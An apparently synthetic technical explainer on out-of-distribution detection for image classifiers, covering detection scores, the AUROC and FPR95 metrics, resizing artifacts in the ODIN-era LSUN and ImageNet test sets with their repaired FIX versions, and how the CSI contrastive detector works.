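# Hard out-of-distribution benchmarks for image classifiers

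## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is added to an image classifier to decide whether each incoming image belongs to any of the classes the classifier was trained on. The classifier cannot do this alone because it gives every input a label from a fixed list, so a food classifier will label a selfie as some dish. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and a more serious one, a driving system that should hand control back to the driver when it encounters an object absent from its training data. Images of the known classes, of the same kind as the training images, are in-distribution (ID). Images from outside the training distribution are OOD, which in most of the literature means images of a class the classifier was not trained on.

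The classifier is usually a neural network that processes the image in layers. Its second-to-last layer outputs the feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the image (512 of them in ResNet-18, a common small network). The final layer turns the feature vector into logits, one number per class. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. A detector uses the feature vector, the logits or the probabilities to compute a single number, the detection score, which should be high when the image looks in-distribution. The system accepts images that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a person or another fallback.

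Nobody can collect samples of every unknown class in advance, so practitioners usually set the threshold using only in-distribution images, for instance at the value where the detector accepts 95% of them.

Neighbouring fields work on nearly the same problem under other names. In open-set recognition, a classifier must also reject unknown classes, but benchmarks usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes. Papers on OOD detection mostly take one whole dataset as ID and several others as OOD. Novelty detection often treats all the training images as a single "normal" class. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers use the terms interchangeably despite these differences.

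### The datasets

Five image collections come up again and again:

- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck; 50,000 of them are for training.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images, from the same source, in 100 classes that include kinds of fish, flowers, trees and household devices.
- ImageNet-1k contains about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.
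- LSUN is a large collection of photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and churches. Researchers crop or shrink them before giving them to a CIFAR classifier.
- SVHN consists of digits from photographs of house numbers.

The name "ImageNet-R" refers to two different datasets: a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs (here called ImageNet-Resize) and a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes (here called ImageNet-Renditions).

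### Four kinds of score

The oldest score is softmax confidence, the largest of the class probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), after finding that OOD images tend to get lower top probabilities than correctly classified ones. Only the ordering of the scores is informative, because a classifier of handwritten digits averaged 91% confidence when they fed it random noise.

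The energy score is computed from the logits instead of the softmax probabilities. For logits f₁ to f_K, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compute it as log(exp f₁ + … + exp f_K), the negative of free energy in physics. Subtracting 4 from every logit lowers this score by 4 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the score keeps information about the overall size of the logits that softmax discards. In the paper's example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gives a CIFAR-10 image a softmax confidence of 1.0 and an SVHN image 0.99, while their energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11.

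The Mahalanobis score is computed from the feature vector. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) compute the mean feature vector μ of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that describes how training images spread around their class means. For a new image with feature vector z, the squared distance to each class is (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ). This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where training images vary little. The score is the negative of the smallest squared distance.

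This assumes that the feature vectors in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, which real ones may not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) avoids that assumption. Its method scales every feature vector to length one and measures the distance from the new image to its k-th closest training image, with k set to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. The score is the negative of that distance.

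Which score works best depends heavily on the OOD images. Sun and colleagues compared scores on one CIFAR-10 network, with thresholds that accepted 95% of the ID images. The Mahalanobis score wrongly accepted 9% of the SVHN digits but 84% of the Places365 scene photographs. The nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted 28% of the digits and 48% of the scenes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark and software toolkit, compared nearly 40 methods and found none that led on every benchmark.

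All four scores can be added to a classifier that is already trained. Other methods change the training, and some of these use auxiliary outliers, which are extra images that the researchers assume to be OOD. Liu and colleagues used auxiliary outliers in a further round of training and cut the average share of OOD images that their energy detector wrongly accepted from 33% to 3%. Because the effect can be this large, a fair comparison has to separate detectors that use auxiliary outliers from those that don't.

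### AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a poor measure because a detector that accepts every image has high accuracy on a test with few OOD images. Researchers therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on choosing a particular threshold. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so random guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

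A detector in use needs a threshold, though. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID images pass. Lower is better. Lee and colleagues instead report the share of OOD images that the detector catches at that threshold, so their 96.42% on SVHN corresponds to an FPR95 of 3.58%.

To see how AUROC and FPR95 relate, suppose the scores of ID and OOD images are normally distributed with means of 2 and 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. The difference between their scores is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation √2 (about 1.41), so the AUROC is about 92%. The threshold for FPR95 is 0.355, which is 1.645 standard deviations below the ID mean. About 36% of OOD images score above that threshold,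 so the FPR95 is about 36%.

So more than a third of the unknown images get through, even with a high AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested calling anything above 90% "excellent", though they warned that such labels were debatable. With curves of this shape, lowering FPR95 to 5% would require means 3.29 standard deviations apart, which would raise the AUROC to 99%, so the last few points of AUROC can make a large difference to how many unknown images get through.

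On real images, AUROC and FPR95 can rank two scores in opposite orders. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and SVHN as the OOD set, Liu and colleagues measured a slightly better AUROC for softmax confidence (91.9%) than for energy (91.0%), but a clearly better FPR95 for energy (35.6%) than for softmax (48.5%). AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas FPR95 depends on a single one, which the lowest-scoring ID images determine.

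Here the ID images are the positive class, as they are for Lee, Liu, Sun and their colleagues. OpenOOD v1.5 treats OOD images as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD images. Swapping the labels doesn't change AUROC, which is the chance that an ID image outscores an OOD image under either convention. It generally does change FPR95, so comparing FPR95 across papers requires checking which convention each one uses. In the invented case, FPR95 stays at 36% only because the two curves are equally wide. If the OOD curve has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, FPR95 is 43% with ID as positive and 90% with OOD as positive, while the AUROC is 81% under both conventions.

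Neither measure depends on how common unknown images are, which makes detectors easier to compare but can mislead a user. Suppose 100 images in a stream of 10,000 show unknown classes. At its 95% threshold, the detector with the two equally wide curves rejects about 64 of these and 495 of the known ones, so only about one rejection in nine is correct. Some papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does vary with the proportion of unknown images.

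### Semantic and covariate shift

For a classifier whose only classes are cat and dog, a photograph of a leopard is a semantic shift because its class is new, and neither label is right. A cartoon of a dog is a covariate shift because only the style is new, and "dog" is still the right label. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes, giving an unfamiliar bicycle as an example of semantic shift and familiar objects at night as an example of covariate shift. An image can shift along both axes, as a cartoon leopard would.

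Whether a detector should reject the cartoon dog depends on the detector's purpose, and researchers have given different answers. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) observed that earlier work either left style-shifted images of known classes out of the test or counted them as OOD. They objected that this contradicts a central aim of machine learning, coping with data unlike the training set. They proposed full-spectrum detection, in which a detector must accept these images and still reject unknown classes. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, likewise count an image as ID if it has no semantic shift. The 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues allows exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a cautious system may be right to reject anything that deviates from its training data.

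Whether an image is OOD therefore depends on the classifier. SVHN digits are OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but in one full-spectrum benchmark, where the classifier has learned handwritten digits, the same images are covariate-shifted ID images that the detector should accept.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Unknown classes also differ in how closely they resemble the known ones. For the cat and dog classifier, a leopard is near-OOD and a house number is far-OOD. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) credits this distinction to earlier work by Winkens and colleagues. It gives the example of a CIFAR-100 classifier, for which CIFAR-10 is near-OOD and SVHN is far-OOD. Detectors do much worse on the near set.

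How close an OOD set is to the ID images depends on appearance as well as meaning. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues define a near-OOD set as one that differs from the ID images only in class, and a far-OOD set as one that also has a strong covariate shift. Under that definition, a detector can do well on far-OOD images just by detecting that they look different, whatever they show. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 work as a near-OOD pair because both come from the same larger collection of tiny images and so look broadly alike.

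There is no agreed line between near and far OOD sets. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sort the sets by content, counting pictures of objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k are so diverse that a division by content is ambiguous, so there they sort by how badly existing detectors perform. "Near" then means hard, and a low score on a near-OOD set is not evidence that resemblance to the ID data caused the difficulty. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) instead computes four distances between datasets with CLIP, a network trained on images paired with captions, and uses a clustering algorithm to form near, mid and far groups. The choice of distance still matters. With Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as the ID set, SVHN is far away by the distances that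 compare whole collections of images, whereas Places365 and a set of textures differ from the near sets only by the distances that take classes into account.

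## Resizing artifacts and the repaired test sets LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX)

Many researchers tested CIFAR classifiers on the small photographs released with ODIN, a detector that Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) proposed in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN takes a trained classifier, divides its logits by a large constant before the softmax, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. The shift tends to raise the softmax confidence of ID images more than that of OOD images, which makes the two groups easier to separate.

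Liang and his co-authors took 10,000 test images in 200 classes from Tiny ImageNet and 10,000 test images of ten kinds of scene from LSUN. They made two sets from each source, one by cropping a random 32 by 32 pixel patch from every image and one by shrinking the whole image to that size. The shrunken Tiny ImageNet set, which they named TinyImageNet (resize), is called ImageNet-Resize here. They also shrank 8,925 scene photographs from the iSUN collection.

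ODIN scored very well on the resized sets. With a DenseNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced FPR95 from 33.6% with plain softmax confidence to 3.8% on resized LSUN, and from 40.8% to 7.5% on ImageNet-Resize. Its AUROC was 99.2% on resized LSUN and 98.5% on ImageNet-Resize. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, its AUROC was lower, at 91.5% and 90.7%.

Liang and colleagues had some reason to consider the shrunken images harder than the cropped ones. They measured a statistical distance between each OOD set and CIFAR-100, and the cropped sets tended to be further away. They argued that a shrunken photograph looks more like a CIFAR image because it keeps the overall layout of a scene, while a crop contains only a local piece.

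Other researchers soon adopted the sets. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) took them from ODIN's project page, as did *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019). *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), a comparison of detectors, still used the resized versions a year after other researchers had reported a flaw in them.

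### Noise from shrinking

In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) proposed Contrasting Shifted Instances (CSI), a detector that trains a network partly by contrasting each image with rotated copies of itself. While testing it, they noticed that ODIN's resized images contained artifacts "due to incorrect resizing procedure". Their appendix shows examples, describes the noise as the product of broken image operations, and cites a Twitter post that had also reported it. They don't identify the operation or explain how it went wrong.

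The likely mechanism is aliasing. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu) explains it in the context of evaluating image generators. An image shrunk by a factor of eight in each dimension has one pixel for every 64 in the original. The crudest method simply keeps one of the 64. Fine detail, such as fabric or foliage, then appears in the small image as coarse patterns and speckle that were never in the scene. The standard remedy is to blur the image before dropping pixels, using a wider blur the more the image is shrunk.

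To see the difference, suppose a row of twelve pixels has thin bright stripes, with the values 0, 0, 90 repeated four times, and has to shrink to three pixels.

- Keeping every fourth pixel, starting with the first, gives 0, 0, 90.
- Averaging only the two middle pixels of each block of four, as bilinear interpolation does when its filter has a fixed width, gives 45, 45, 0.
- Averaging all four pixels of each block gives 22.5, 22.5, 45.

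The true average brightness is 30 everywhere. Full averaging stays closest to it, while the crude method turns an even texture into an isolated bright dot. The fixed-width filter falls in between and gets worse as the image is shrunk further, because it ignores more of the pixels.

Many programmers unknowingly use a fixed-width filter. Parmar and colleagues found that the Python image library Pillow widens its filter to match the shrinking factor, but the resizing functions they tested in OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch don't by default. When those functions shrank images a lot, the results resembled those of simply dropping pixels.

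Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, state that earlier papers, including ODIN's, often shrank OOD test images with linear interpolation. They found that this creates "severe aliasing artifacts" which make the images easy to detect, so they switched to Lanczos interpolation, which uses a more elaborate filter. Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, consider nearest-neighbour resizing, which drops pixels, the closest match to ODIN's resized LSUN. The two accounts are compatible because linear interpolation with a fixed-width filter comes close to dropping pixels when the reduction is large. In the ODIN paper, Liang and his co-authors wrote only that they downsampled the images, and nobody in this group of papers traced the aliasing to the original code, so its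 presence in the released files remains a well-supported inference.

ImageNet-Resize may have a second source of noise. It was made from Tiny ImageNet, which consists of ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) reports artificial noise in those images as well. Some of the noise in ImageNet-Resize could therefore predate ODIN. Kim, Koo and Hwang shrank the full-size ImageNet photographs again because they wanted to use Tiny ImageNet as a source of auxiliary outliers. Noise would do a different kind of harm there, since a detector trained on noisy outliers could learn to recognise the noise.

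### A detector without a neural network

If the noise is as conspicuous as that, a very simple rule should find it. Tack and colleagues tested this with a score computed directly from the pixels. For an image x, they go through all pairs of neighbouring pixels, square the difference between the two values, and add up the results. They call the sum total variation:

TV(x) = Σ (x₍ᵢ₎ − x₍ⱼ₎)², over all pairs of neighbours i and j

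The smoothness score is the distance between this sum and its average over the M training images:

s(x) = | TV(x) − (1/M) Σₘ TV(xₘ) |

A large value marks the image as OOD, so the negative of s serves as a detection score in the usual sense.

A smooth row of four pixels with the values 10, 20, 30 and 40 has a total variation of 300, the sum of the squared differences between neighbours (100 + 100 + 100). The same values in a jagged order, 10, 40, 20, 30, give 900 + 400 + 100 = 1,400, although the average and range of brightness are unchanged. If rows in the training set average 400 and the score is the distance from that average, the smooth row scores 100 and the jagged one 1,000. A completely flat row has a total variation of 0 and scores 400, so the rule also flags images that are too smooth.

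With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, this rule reached an AUROC of 95.70% on resized LSUN and 90.53% on ImageNet-Resize, according to the appendix to *CSI*. The rule does not identify what an image shows. On CIFAR-100, whose images come from the same source as CIFAR-10's, it scored 52.14%, close to guessing.

The pixel rule outperformed a trained network on both resized test sets, so a researcher could have reported it as an improvement. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in the same paper, scored by softmax confidence, reached 90.7% on resized LSUN and 88.3% on ImageNet-Resize.

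A high score on this check doesn't prove bad resizing. The rule also scored 85.88% on SVHN, where no one has reported a resizing fault. House-number digits on plain backgrounds probably have much less pixel variation than CIFAR photographs, and because the formula takes an absolute value, it treats too little variation the same as too much. The case against the resized sets therefore depends on their visible noise and on how the score changed after a proper resize.

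### How Tack and colleagues built the repaired sets

Tack and colleagues made two replacements, LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX), each with 10,000 images. They shrank the images with the Resize function of torchvision, the image library that accompanies PyTorch. This function differs from the PyTorch operation that produces aliasing. For an ordinary image loaded with Pillow, it uses Pillow's resizing, which widens its filter properly.

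LSUN (FIX) contains 1,000 images drawn at random from each of the ten scene classes in LSUN's training set. ImageNet (FIX) contains 10,000 images drawn at random from the training set of ImageNet-30, a selection of 30 ImageNet classes. It excludes four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10: airliner, ambulance, parking meter and schooner. An airliner is an airplane, an ambulance is a road vehicle, and a schooner is a ship. Parking meters were presumably excluded because photographs of them tend to include parked cars.

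"FIX" means that the resize operation has been repaired. It's easy to misread as "unchanging", especially since each set is also a fixed sample. Tack and colleagues released the images for download, along with the scripts that generate them. Following the same recipe with a new random draw produces a different test set. Kim and her co-authors made one this way and gave it almost the same name, LSUN-FIX, with a hyphen. It has 4,000 images.

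The pixel rule stopped working on the repaired sets, where its AUROC was 44.13% for LSUN (FIX) and 52.76% for ImageNet (FIX). The LSUN value is below 50% because the repaired images were, more often than not, closer to the CIFAR-10 training average than CIFAR-10 test images were. Reversing the rule would raise it to only about 56%, so this statistic does little to separate the two sets.

### Scores on the old and the repaired sets

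Trained detectors may not have used this easy cue, but if they did, their scores should fall once it is removed. Tack and colleagues ran several detectors on both versions, all with a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 as the ID set. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Detector | Resized LSUN | LSUN (FIX) | ImageNet-Resize | ImageNet (FIX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score (no network) | 95.7 | 44.1 | 90.5 | 52.8 |
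| Rotation prediction, no class labels | 89.2 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 |
| GOAD, no class labels | 89.3 | 78.8 | 91.8 | 83.3 |
| CSI, no class labels | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |
| Cross-entropy classifier | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 |
| SupCLR classifier | 92.8 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 90.5 |
| CSI with class labels | 96.3 | 92.1 | 96.2 | 92.4 |

Rotation prediction trains a network to recognise whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, on the assumption that it will be less accurate on unfamiliar images. GOAD is a related method. The cross-entropy classifier is an ordinary classifier, while SupCLR's training also pulls images of the same class together in feature space.

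Every detector did worse on the repaired sets. Rotation prediction lost 11.5 points on LSUN and CSI without labels lost 7.2, while the cross-entropy classifier lost only 3.2 on LSUN and 0.9 on ImageNet. SupCLR's loss of 1.2 points on LSUN is smaller than the variation between its training runs.

The drop in AUROC points understates the change for a detector that started with a high AUROC. CSI trained without labels wrongly ranked 2.5% of random pairs of one LSUN and one CIFAR-10 image on the original set and 9.7% on the repaired set, almost four times as many. For rotation prediction, the error rate roughly doubled, from 10.8% to 22.3%. CSI stayed ahead of the other methods trained without labels, so in this experiment the repair changed the scores more than the ranking of the methods.

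### The same photographs, shrunk in four ways

The differences in the table cannot be attributed to the artifact alone, because the photographs changed along with the resize operation. The change is modest for LSUN, since both versions show ten kinds of scene, but one comes from the test part of the collection and the other from the training part. It is large for ImageNet, where the old set covers 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet and the new one covers 26 classes from a different selection.

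The two ImageNet sets also differ in how much they overlap with CIFAR-10's classes. Tiny ImageNet includes cats, for example, which are also a CIFAR-10 class, so a good detector loses points for accepting them. Tack and colleagues removed the classes they considered overlapping. This change alone should have raised scores on the repaired set, so the artifact's effect on ImageNet might be larger than it appears in the table. But the 26 classes may also be harder or easier than the 200 to tell from CIFAR-10, and the table doesn't show whether they are.

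Anirudh and Thiagarajan isolated the effect of resizing, at least for LSUN, by shrinking the same 10,000 test images with four of Pillow's methods. Nearest-neighbour resizing produces aliasing, while the other three methods prevent it by blurring. The two researchers then ran four detectors on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives FPR95 in percent; lower is better.

| Detector | Nearest | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
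|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices | 1.8 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 46.3 |
| AMP | 7.1 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Energy | 28.6 | 34.5 | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| Softmax confidence | 41.5 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 45.3 |

The Gram matrices detector checks whether the network's features occur in the same combinations as they do on training images. It wrongly accepted fewer than 2 in 100 of the aliased images, but nearly half of the same photographs when they were shrunk properly. AMP, the method Anirudh and Thiagarajan propose, makes several predictions for an image relative to randomly chosen training images and lowers its confidence when those predictions disagree. Its error rate about doubled on the properly shrunk images but was still the lowest of the four methods. Softmax confidence did only slightly worse on them than on the aliased images.

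The artifact can therefore change which method looks best. Gram matrices ranked first on the aliased images but last on the bicubic ones, behind plain softmax. This effect is larger than in the results of Tack and colleagues, where the leading method stayed first.

Gram matrices first became popular for describing an image's texture regardless of its layout, which may explain why this detector was so sensitive to speckle. Softmax confidence depends on the network's final class scores, where fine-grained noise has less influence. That explanation fits the small drops in performance of the two classifiers trained with ordinary labels in the table from Tack and colleagues, but it doesn't fit every result. When Anirudh and Thiagarajan used CIFAR-100 as the ID set, FPR95 rose from 52.4% on aliased images to 84.9% on bilinear ones for the energy score, which also comes from the classifier's logits,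 and from 69.0% to 80.0% for softmax confidence.

Using softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, Anirudh and Thiagarajan measured an AUROC of 94.0% on images resized with nearest-neighbour interpolation and between 91.6% and 92.4% on images resized with other methods, a difference of about two points due to resizing alone. Tack and colleagues found a difference of 3.2 points when the photographs changed as well. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the artifact accounts for much of the LSUN drop. There is no equivalent experiment here for ImageNet.

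The repair barely changed some detectors' scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* (Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen, 2021) tested several methods on resized LSUN and on LSUN (FIX), again with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. A detector built on features from SCAN, a method that groups images into clusters without labels, scored 92.4% on resized LSUN and 92.1% on LSUN (FIX). The paper's own method starts from a network trained on ImageNet and adapts it to such clusters. Its score rose from 95.4% to 95.7% with a ResNet-152 but fell from 98.6% to 94.3% with a smaller ResNet-18. A competing method that also starts from ImageNet training rose from 90.6% to 92.6%.

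If the artifact were the only difference between the two sets and always helped detection, a higher score on the repaired set would be surprising. The rise may reflect the change of sample, or networks trained on so many full-size photographs that speckle doesn't register as unfamiliar. Cohen and colleagues don't investigate the cause. A good score on the old LSUN set doesn't prove that a detector was picking up noise, so each method has to be tested on clean images to find out.

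ODIN itself did less well in a comparison by Wang and colleagues, who shrank their images with Lanczos interpolation and tested ODIN against softmax confidence on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. On LSUN the two had nearly the same AUROC, 90.26% for ODIN and 90.16% for softmax, but ODIN's FPR95 was worse, at 50.28% against 33.24%. In the original paper, ODIN had cut FPR95 substantially on every network and every set of shrunken photographs.

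Not all of this can be attributed to the artifact, because the networks and the tuning also differ. Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's two settings separately for each OOD set, using 1,000 held-out images from that set. If those images contain artificial noise, the settings may be suited to detecting the noise, though Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images made little difference.

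### The Mahalanobis detector on LSUN-FIX

Kim and colleagues note that the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues had a published AUROC of 98.2% with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and resized LSUN as the OOD set. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark it reached 51.76%, hardly better than guessing, and they dropped it from their comparison.

The two figures belong to different experiments:

- The 98.2% refers to a network trained on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, tested on the old resized LSUN images.
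- The 51.76% refers to a network trained on CIFAR-40, which consists of 40 of those 100 classes with 18,000 training images, tested on the 4,000 images of LSUN-FIX.

The resize operation, the sample of LSUN images and the training data all changed at once. Tuning may also have contributed. The full detector sums distances from several network layers, using weights that Lee and colleagues fitted on a validation set containing OOD images. Kim and her co-authors object to tuning on images from the test distribution, and they tune methods that need it on a separate external set.

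Still, the smaller training set can't explain the whole collapse. On the same CIFAR-40 task and LSUN-FIX images, softmax confidence reached 70.50% and ODIN 72.38%. Those poor scores show that the task is hard, but they are well above chance, so something specific to the Mahalanobis detector also failed. Its advantage on the noisy images may have come mostly from the early layers, which respond to edges and fine texture. The Mahalanobis score also did poorly on Places365 scenes in the comparison by Sun and colleagues, which is consistent with this explanation.

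Two detectors in the benchmark did much better on LSUN-FIX. Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier to assign equal probability to every class on auxiliary outliers, reached 86.93%, and the energy score with further training on outliers reached 86.17%. Both were trained on 79,000 repaired Tiny ImageNet images. Those images had been properly resized in the same way as the test images, so leftover aliasing is unlikely to explain the improvement. But the detectors may have learned what shrunken photographs from outside CIFAR generally look like.

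The repaired LSUN and ImageNet photographs can still differ from CIFAR images in colour, compression or framing, because the pixel rule tests only smoothness. Kim and colleagues concede that they can't remove every such bias from test sets built from other datasets. They consider near-OOD sets safer when the known and unknown classes come from the same dataset, as with CIFAR-40 and the remaining 60 classes of CIFAR-100. On that split, softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 72.16%, only slightly above its score on LSUN-FIX.

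## How CSI works and how it scored on hard test sets

CSI, the detector that came with the repaired test sets, can learn from images without class labels. In 2020 the best detectors of this kind trained a network to recognise how an image had been rotated or shifted. Tack and colleagues combined that idea with contrastive learning, a method of training without labels that had recently produced very good image features. They tested most of their design choices on one-class CIFAR-10, where the network trains on images of a single class, such as cats, and must then reject the other nine. They repeated the test with each class and averaged the ten AUROCs.

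### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network to tell individual images apart. CSI builds on a version called SimCLR, which makes two altered copies of every image in a training batch. For each copy, it enlarges a random crop of the image to the original size, flips it half the time, and often changes or removes the colours. SimCLR then trains the network to give similar feature vectors to the two copies of one image, called a positive pair, and dissimilar vectors to copies of other images, called negatives.

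For a copy with feature vector z, whose partner has the feature vector z⁺, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z, z′)/τ) ]

The sum runs over the partner and all the negatives. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature τ, which Tack and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

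Suppose the partner has a similarity of 0.9 and two negatives each have a similarity of 0.1. The fraction is then 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. If one negative had a similarity of 0.8 instead, the loss would double to 0.70, and training would move that negative away.

A network that does well at this task has to encode features that identify an image despite changes in crop and colour. Its representations of images from unknown classes then tend to be further from those of the training images. When Tack and colleagues trained plain SimCLR on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 images were less similar to their nearest training image than CIFAR-10 test images were. On one-class CIFAR-10, plain SimCLR reached an AUROC of 87.9%, compared with 90.1% for the best earlier method. Without random crops, it scored only 55.7%.

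### Rotated copies as negatives

SimCLR's usual alterations don't include rotation. In the original SimCLR experiments, treating a rotated copy as a positive sometimes made the features worse for classification. Tack and colleagues used rotated copies as negatives instead. Each photograph enters the batch in four orientations (0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees), and the loss treats these as four different images.

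A batch of 512 images therefore holds 128 photographs. With two altered copies of each image, every copy has one partner and 1,022 negatives, six of which show the same photograph in another orientation. These six are hard to separate from the original because they have much the same colours and textures, so the network has to encode how the object's parts are arranged.

The rotated copies are meant to stand in for OOD images. In their *CSI* poster, Tack and colleagues describe them as "nearby, but not too nearby" outliers. They also tried using real images from outside the training set as negatives, but detection got worse. They attribute this to the loss, which also trains the network to distinguish the outside images from one another, which doesn't help detection.

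To choose a transformation, the researchers behind CSI trained plain SimCLR and measured its AUROC at separating original images from transformed ones. They call this score the transformation's "OOD-ness". Computing it requires no OOD images, so anyone can do it for a new dataset. They then added each transformation to the training, once as a positive and once as a negative. The table gives the resulting AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10, in percent, where plain SimCLR scores 87.9.

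| Transformation | OOD-ness | Copies pulled together | Copies pushed apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2 | 76.5 | 94.3 |
| Shuffling the parts of the image | 83.8 | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Blanking out a patch | 79.5 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Blur | 76.0 | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| Noise | 74.4 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Keeping only the edges | 69.2 | 85.0 | 88.3 |

Using rotated copies as positives, which pulls them together, lowered the score by 11.4 points, while using them as negatives, which pushes them apart, raised it by 6.4. Rotation and shuffling had the highest OOD-ness, and they lowered the score most as positives and raised it most as negatives. Among the other four transformations, OOD-ness predicts the benefit poorly, since blanking out a patch ranks above blur and noise but helped less than either.

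### Naming the rotation

CSI also trains the network on a second task, in which a linear layer on top predicts each image's rotation. Tack and colleagues add this layer's ordinary classification loss to the contrastive loss with equal weight. To predict the rotation of cat images, the network has to learn where a cat's ears and legs normally are. That knowledge may not carry over to an unfamiliar object, in which case the layer's output for the correct rotation should be lower.

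The 94.3% AUROC in the table is for the complete method, so it overstates the effect of pushing rotated copies apart. With the contrastive loss alone, using rotated copies as negatives raised AUROC from 87.9% to 91.6%, and some of that gain may come from averaging the score over rotations. Training only to predict the rotation gave 88.6%.

CSI's features were no better than plain SimCLR's at separating the known classes. On CIFAR-10's ten classes, a linear classifier reached 90.19% accuracy when trained on CSI features and 90.48% when trained on SimCLR features.

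### The detection score

The basic score for an image is its cosine similarity to the nearest training image, multiplied by the length (norm) of its feature vector. The similarity is low if the image resembles nothing in the training set. The reason the norm should help is less obvious, because the loss depends only on the directions of the vectors.

Tack and colleagues nevertheless found that ID images had longer feature vectors than OOD images, and that the norm separated the two groups better as training went on. They suspect that lengthening the vectors is an easy way for the network to make a positive pair more similar. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If their shared first component grows from 3 to 6 and their second components stay the same, the similarity rises to 0.95. Training has this effect more on images like those in the training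 set than on unfamiliar ones.

On one-class CIFAR-10, AUROC was 90.1% with similarity alone, 92.7% with the norm alone and 93.3% with both. The norm mattered more on ImageNet-30, where similarity alone gave 83.2% and the norm alone 88.6%.

The nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues discards the norm by scaling every vector to length one. They too observed that ID images have longer vectors, but their score uses Euclidean distance, and long vectors can lie far apart even when they point in similar directions. Without the scaling, their detector did much worse.

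CSI computes its basic score for each of the four rotations of a test image, comparing the image with training images in the same orientation. For each rotation, it also takes the rotation-naming layer's output for the correct rotation. It divides each of these eight numbers by its average over the training images, so that no rotation dominates, and adds the results. A typical training image therefore scores about 8, and an unfamiliar one should score less.

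With the fully trained network, the basic score for a single orientation reached 91.3%. The similarity-and-norm score over all four rotations reached 93.3%, the rotation-naming score 93.8%, and the two together 94.3%. The rotation-naming score alone therefore performs nearly as well as the two combined, but only on features that contrastive training has improved. It reached 88.6% when the network was trained only to name rotations.

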